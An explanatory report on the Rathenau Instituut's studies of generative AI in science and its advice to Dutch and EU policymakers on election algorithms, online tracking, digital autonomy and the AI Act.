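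In the "craft science" future, researchers use AI selectively and only as support, and they remain fully responsible for their methods and conclusions. They publish less and do more checking. The appeal is a lower workload and reproducible results, at a time when AI makes it easy to produce poor papers quickly. But researchers may use only models they can explain and check. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude the most capable systems, which even their developers do not fully understand.

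### What the experts disagreed about

About 25 experts met on 31 March 2026 to work out what each future would require. According to the Rathenau Instituut's *Verslag dialoogbijeenkomst* (2026), some wanted to combine the three futures, for instance by building a research twin that is fast but also reliable and transparent. Others thought this hid the need to choose, because money spent on curating data and building better models cannot also pay for the extra staff and training that craft science needs.

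Few participants supported a fourth future in which science bans generative AI altogether. Many feared that a ban would isolate Dutch science, although a few thought it would still be useful to work out this future for comparison.

Experts in a backcasting exercise can explain what they want from science and which wishes conflict, but whether they agree about the technology's limits is weak evidence of where those limits are. Some experts at the meeting wrongly believed that generative AI had already reached its ceiling. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

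Two days after OpenAI's release, the Rathenau Instituut published *AI in de wetenschap 5*, which contains interviews with ten mathematicians and physicists at Dutch universities. The interviews must therefore predate most of that autumn's AI results in mathematics, and are best read as an account of how theoretical researchers worked just before them. Ten people are too few to show how common any habit was.

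The ten researchers mostly used commercial models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, often on subscriptions they paid for themselves. They used AI in almost every stage of research, from summarising articles and testing ideas to writing code and reviewing other people's papers. They sometimes relied on a model to find errors in an article's logic or calculations.

Their reasons had much to do with how science is organised. Universities expect researchers to publish and review a lot, and AI has increased the number of articles that need reviewing. Some interviewees were also racing a handful of colleagues abroad to the next breakthrough, and in such small fields a chatbot could be a welcome way to discuss ideas. A researcher who stopped using AI on principle would mainly fall behind, so it is difficult to leave the problem to individual conscience.

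A few of them experimented with AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. Theoretical physicists could already use agents that help to sharpen a research question, generate data, write code and draft the article. Even the accelerating future looks cautious by comparison, because people in it still define the problems in 2040. In none of the institute's three futures do AI systems do most of the research themselves. This is a serious omission, since such a future would raise harder questions about who understands the results and who can stop the work.

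### Seven choices

The final report, *Regie over AI in de wetenschap* ("Control over AI in science"), came out in October 2026. Dutch experts were deeply divided about the role that generative AI should have in science, as Monterie (2026), in *Diepe verdeeldheid over generatieve ai in de wetenschap*, reported. The researchers named seven themes on which administrators and policymakers need to choose. The plans for the three futures and the proposals from the March meeting give an idea of how far apart the options are:

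| Theme | Accelerating science | Shared science | Craft science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research integrity | New agreements on transparency and checks for heavy AI use | A revised code of conduct to match a new way of assessing research | Codes that strictly regulate AI use |
| Training | Researchers learn to direct a team of AI models | Researchers and citizens learn what AI can and cannot do | Students learn responsible use from their bachelor's degree on |
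| Publishing | AI systems exchange data directly, and researchers discuss what they mean | Researchers, professionals and citizens review work together | A maximum number of publications per researcher |
| Funding | Money for data, infrastructure and models | Money for citizen science supported by AI | Fewer competitions, more lotteries and team grants |
| Recognition and rewards | Credit for new roles, such as data curator | Careers that alternate between research and other work | Credit for reproducible research, with or without AI |
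| Society and business | Close cooperation with companies, governments and citizens | Citizens as equal partners | Cooperation with companies only where strictly necessary |
| Infrastructure | European computing facilities and open models | Open-source models under collective ownership | Preferably tools from the public domain |

One of the report's three scenarios for 2040 includes a legal ban on irresponsible use of generative AI. This is much narrower than the total ban that most experts rejected in March, but someone would still have to define "irresponsible", and the scenarios suggest very different definitions.

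The researchers welcomed the guidelines that Dutch institutions were already drawing up, but thought that rules for AI would not be enough. Academic careers, research funding and publishing were overloaded and controversial before ChatGPT, and AI adds to the strain. The researchers urged those responsible to decide soon, while they still have a choice. Some of the measures do not depend on how good AI becomes. A limit on publications, for example, would give reviewers more time per article whether or not the authors had used a chatbot.

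## Advice to parliament, the cabinet and the EU, and what came of it

Ministries and members of parliament asked for several of the institute's AI studies. It is easy to show that they received the advice but much harder to show that it changed a decision, because officials are often already working on the same problem.

### How advice reaches politicians

The institute keeps some staff time free for questions from parliament. According to the Dutch House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer, 2025), the institute takes on requests that fit its legal task and work programme if it has the capacity, and can then do the work free of charge. Its researchers also send messages to parliament and take part in round tables, where they present a position paper and answer questions.

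Other public bodies commission studies too. Under Cuppen, the Rathenau Instituut studied how digital technology might change human interaction over ten years, and what that would mean for the work of the intelligence service AIVD, which commissioned the study. The institute advised the legislature to limit the use of new data sources and to clarify who supervises that use. The AIVD probably did not want that advice, which suggests that clients do not decide the institute's conclusions.

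### Algorithms and election interference

In 2024 Romania's constitutional court ordered a new round of the presidential election, partly because of an online campaign on TikTok. This worried Dutch politicians. On 10 September 2025 the House committee on digital affairs proposed asking the institute about the role in election interference of recommendation algorithms, which select and rank the posts each user sees. The House agreed on 30 September, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming brief Verzoek aan het Rathenau Instituut* (2025).

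The committee wanted a short report before the municipal elections of March 2026. The institute had already started a project on the subject, so the request suited both sides. The general election on 29 October was only a month away, too soon for any findings to affect that campaign.

The Rathenau Instituut sent parliament the first findings in November, in *Verkiezingsdata onder democratische controle* (2025). Journalists had found hateful AI-generated images in Facebook groups, and had also found that TikTok's algorithm promoted extremist livestreams. Nobody outside the companies could tell whether there had also been coordinated interference, because the platforms had not released the necessary data.

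The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess and limit risks to elections. European Commission guidelines encourage them to publish a review after each election. Meta had published reviews after the European and French elections of 2024 but not after the German and Polish ones, and TikTok had published one only after the Romanian election. The institute suggested that members of parliament ask the interior minister to press for these reviews, or invite the companies to share them.

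The final report, *Scrollend naar de stembus*, came out on 11 March 2026, a week before the municipal elections. Dutch News' *Beware the trolls, institute tells government as elections near* (2026) warned of foreign troll armies. Ex, van Eeden and colleagues (2026) were more careful in the English edition, *Scrolling towards the ballot box*. They read academic, legal and journalistic sources, put written questions to platforms and consulted experts, but did not study whether interference had affected any election result.

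They explained why the algorithms are easy to exploit. Many large platforms rank posts by the likes, comments and viewing time they expect each post to get, because people who stay longer see more advertising. A foreign state can imitate this engagement, for example by using hundreds of fake accounts to spread the same message. The message then looks popular, so the algorithm shows it to real users.

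Meta reported that it had removed 698 million fake accounts in three months, yet the experts thought platforms were neglecting simple measures such as removing fake accounts. Both could be right, since outsiders cannot count the fake accounts that remain. TikTok removed 187,000 fake accounts before the Czech elections, but a network of pro-Russian accounts still drew between five and nine million views. X reported that it had no Dutch-speaking moderators for its 8.2 million users in the Netherlands.

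Ex and colleagues proposed changing the design of platforms, giving outsiders better information, and making society more resilient. Platforms could use "bridging" algorithms, designed to increase trust between groups instead of maximising engagement. In an experiment on X, users thought better of people with other political views when anti-democratic and polarising posts ranked lower. Platforms could also show new accounts to fewer people around elections, though this would hinder honest newcomers as well as fake networks. The researchers also wanted an independent body to detect interference, and they wanted the results of platforms' internal tests to be published.

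They admitted that the effects of their design proposals were unclear, again because researchers could not examine the platforms properly. The study is therefore good evidence that interference is possible and that independent checks are weak, but it cannot show how large the problem is. It also left out chatbots, although more people seem to use them for voting advice. Chatbots may become the harder problem, since they give each voter a private answer.

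### What the cabinet did with the election report

The new coalition had promised to ban "addictive, polarising and anti-democratic algorithms". In a June 2026 position paper, the Rathenau Instituut (2026) warned that a ban could conflict with freedom of expression and argued that changing the algorithms' design would work better.

The Dutch government (2026) responded to the election report on 1 June, in a letter that also covered three other reports. The cabinet wrote that the institute and two other research groups broadly agreed that the 2025 election had been free and fair. Ex and colleagues had not investigated whether it was, and had written that outsiders could not independently determine whether there had been interference. Their study does not support the cabinet's conclusion, though the cabinet had other grounds for it, including the findings of the House's credentials committee.

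The institute had less influence on the cabinet's plans than it seems to have had. The cabinet was setting up an organisation to detect foreign manipulation and wrote that the institute's recommendation fitted this directly, but the interior ministry had been examining the feasibility of such a body before the institute's report came out. The cabinet also promised a study of possible measures such as bridging algorithms, which would draw in particular on proposals by the Dutch media regulator.

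The clearest sign of influence is that the cabinet endorsed a smaller proposal almost exactly as Ex and colleagues had made it. They had suggested asking platforms which changes to their algorithms they had considered or tested, and why they had not introduced them. The question is useful, but it does not oblige a platform to change anything.

Separately, EU rules have reduced one obstacle by letting researchers request non-public platform data. The rules took effect on 29 October 2025, the day of the Dutch election, which was too late for research during that campaign, but they may help with later ones.

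### Online tracking

The House committee on digital affairs had earlier asked the institute how online tracking works and how it affects public values. Online tracking means collecting and analysing what people do on websites and apps, for instance to show them personalised advertisements. The institute responded with *De prijs van gratis internet* ("The price of free internet"), which it published on 18 June 2025, according to the Dutch government's *Kabinetsreactie Rathenau Rapport 'De prijs van gratis internet'* (2025).

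The institute described three policy directions. The first, better protection within the existing system, had not led to structural change. The second was contextual advertising, which matches advertisements to the page instead of the reader. The third was to let people pay for online services directly. The institute urged politicians to consider the last two seriously, because they would remove much of the reason for tracking people.

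Members of both houses discussed the study. In a Senate committee debate, one member recommended it while criticising advertisers who target insecure teenage girls, and asked when the cabinet would respond (Eerste Kamer, 2025).

The Dutch government (2025) responded on 19 December. State secretary Eddie van Marum took the concerns seriously, but left both alternatives to further research and European cooperation. Limiting personalised advertising could hurt small businesses and lead websites to put up paywalls. Van Marum promised public dialogues on the risks of tracking and mentioned extra money for supervision that the government had set aside before the study appeared.

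In its annual report, the Rathenau Instituut presented this letter as an example of its work for parliament. It quoted van Marum as saying he took the concerns seriously, but ended the quotation mid-sentence, before the modest commitments that followed.

Two members raised the study again in June 2026 and got a firmer answer. In the Dutch government's *Voortgang onderhandelingen Omnibus Digitaal* (2026), the Jetten cabinet wrote that the contextual option amounted to a complete ban on personalised advertising and could threaten the funding of free services and independent journalism. Like the institute, it saw very little room for national measures. The option is already in use at Ster, which sells advertising for Dutch public broadcasting. A year after publication, two cabinets had each replied to the study, but neither had changed its policy on personalised advertising because of it.

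### The memorandum to the Jetten cabinet

The institute also gives unsolicited advice. Its early 2026 memorandum, *Naar een beter digitaal Nederland*, covered six ambitions in the new coalition agreement, and AI companions were among its subjects.

The advice started with digital autonomy, the ability of a society to run and shape its digital systems without depending on a few foreign suppliers. Such dependence was already a real danger. The Rathenau Instituut pointed out that the International Criminal Court had felt compelled to change suppliers after the United States threatened its access to Microsoft. Yet the Dutch tax, customs and benefits services had recently decided to move to Microsoft 365.

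The researchers blamed unclear goals as well as purchasing habits. The government had not decided whether it wanted European technology giants, public ownership of some infrastructure, or American suppliers on stricter terms. The researchers advised it to choose, to list the available alternatives and to change what it bought. The institute has the same problem. In 2025 its board found that the institute's own IT was vulnerable and decided to discuss this with the academy.

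Events soon supported the warning. Two D66 members of parliament, Oualhadj and El Boujdaini (2026), cited reports that on 12 June Anthropic had switched off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for everyone except American citizens, after a US export control decision. They asked the cabinet which European model could replace them. Procurement alone cannot solve this, because ministries can buy different office software, but nobody has built an equally capable European model. The members also asked for more computing capacity and a Dutch AI safety institute that could test the most advanced models.

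More computing capacity needs more electricity, and 14,000 Dutch companies were already waiting for a grid connection. Microsoft had avoided restrictions on very large data centres in Amsterdam by splitting one into three towers, which together will use as much power as all the households in Haarlem. The institute proposed judging every data centre under one framework, based on energy goals as well as digital autonomy, under which European data centres might get priority. It also wanted policy to reduce demand. The energy and autonomy aims conflict to some extent, since a country that wants to run its own AI needs more computing power at home.

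The researchers wanted to judge technology in schools and hospitals by its effect on public values. They pointed to signs that generative AI weakens pupils' critical thinking. In healthcare, they cited research that found many studies overestimate the benefits of AI and the savings. Projects also stall after a pilot because the organisations that pay for a system are not always those that benefit.

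The memorandum also urged the cabinet to temper hype about emerging technology, citing neurotechnology (which measures or influences brain activity) and quantum technology as examples. This is sensible advice for a hospital whose supplier promises savings, but it is risky as a general attitude to AI, because anyone who discounted forecasts of AI's abilities in early 2026 would have been badly prepared for its mathematical results that autumn.

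### The case for moving faster

The coalition agreement followed two documents that favour faster progress: the National AI Delta Plan and a report by Peter Wennink, the former head of the chip-machine maker ASML. Like them, it made AI and digitalisation a priority in industrial policy. The coalition wanted new AI infrastructure, wider use of AI by organisations and better digital skills. Wennink also recommended a national AI research centre, according to Oualhadj and El Boujdaini.

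The previous cabinet had made a similar case in December 2025, in reply to the government's advisory council on international affairs (Dutch government, 2025). It expected AI to add value in almost every sector, raise productivity and help to develop medicines. It also thought AI could reduce paperwork in healthcare and give staff more time for a growing number of elderly people. It argued that Europe needed an ambitious strategy because it was behind.

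The coalition and the institute both want AI to be used and some protections to remain, but they disagree about what to do when speed conflicts with other goals. The coalition wants to remove barriers in land use, energy and permits, while the institute points out that some of these rules protect something. The institute also objects to treating adoption as a success in itself, because a widely used system may solve no social problem or cause a new one.

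The previous cabinet had hoped to use AI to halve the time healthcare staff spent on administration, to about a fifth of their working hours. The institute replied that AI can process records faster but does not change the rules that make staff record every action. This is a good reason to change the rules but a weak reason to delay the software, since a nurse who saves an hour a day benefits long before anyone reforms the system. A fair test of AI against public values also has to count the harm of going without a useful technology.

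### Deepfakes, the AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The institute also advises the EU directly. In July 2021, a month before Peters died, its researchers and foreign partners completed a study of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) for the European Parliament. They sorted possible measures by where these apply: the technology, the deepfake's maker, the platforms that spread it, the victim or the audience. The European Commission had already proposed mandatory labels on deepfakes in April 2021, so that requirement, now in the AI Act, did not come from the study.

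In 2026 the main European question was whether the Digital Omnibus would weaken existing law. In its memorandum the institute accepted that simpler rules might be possible, but said they should not come at the expense of people's rights. It was especially concerned about education, which the AI Act treats as high-risk.

The AI part of the Omnibus is now law. The EU adopted the final text on 29 June 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The AI Act keeps its risk-based structure, but the duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2027 or 2028, depending on the system, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The original date for many of these systems, including those used in education, was August 2026.

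The institute's objection to delay therefore failed, but its fear of weaker protection came true only in part. The Omnibus adds prohibited practices and gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. It also extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, which may help developers find discrimination but reduces privacy somewhat. According to AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, the duty to label deepfakes was not postponed.

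The Dutch cabinet had more success with an objection of its own. In late 2025 it argued that the Commission's proposal to make deadlines depend on a later decision created uncertainty. The final law has fixed dates.

The part on data protection was still under negotiation in November 2026. Talks among the member states had stalled in June because some wanted to change the GDPR more drastically. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the governments agreed on a position on 21 October and still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported that the governments would keep the existing definition of personal data. But Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, criticised their position for weakening data protection and opening personal data to AI training.

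The Jetten cabinet also insisted that the Omnibus must not lower the GDPR's level of protection. This matches the Rathenau Instituut's advice, but the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had raised the same concern in November 2025, before the memorandum appeared. The cabinet's position is weak evidence that either institute persuaded it.

### Citations and evaluations

Education policy offers better evidence, because there it is at least possible to trace how an idea spread. In March 2025 the government endorsed public values as a condition for responsible digital education. According to the memorandum, it was following a 2023 report by the research firm Dialogic, which drew on a study the institute had published in 2022. Practice has changed less. Primary schools still depend heavily on large technology companies, and the quality of digital teaching materials remains unclear.

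The institute's strongest recent claim of influence concerns radioactive waste rather than AI. Its board wrote in the 2025 annual report that the institute's advice on storing the waste had helped to bring about a rethink of policy, and that the infrastructure ministry was working with the Dutch research council on new, interdisciplinary research. If that is right, the advice affected the ministry's actions as well as its documents. However, this is the institute's own account, and it claims only part of the credit.

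Official evaluations can provide a more independent view. After an evaluation that the education ministry commissioned in 2024, the institute set up its sounding-board groups. It also introduced a review every two years, in which outside scientists and users of its work judge a selection of its studies. Users can judge whether a report was clear and useful, but reviewers would also need to know what officials were planning before they read it to find out whether it changed a decision.
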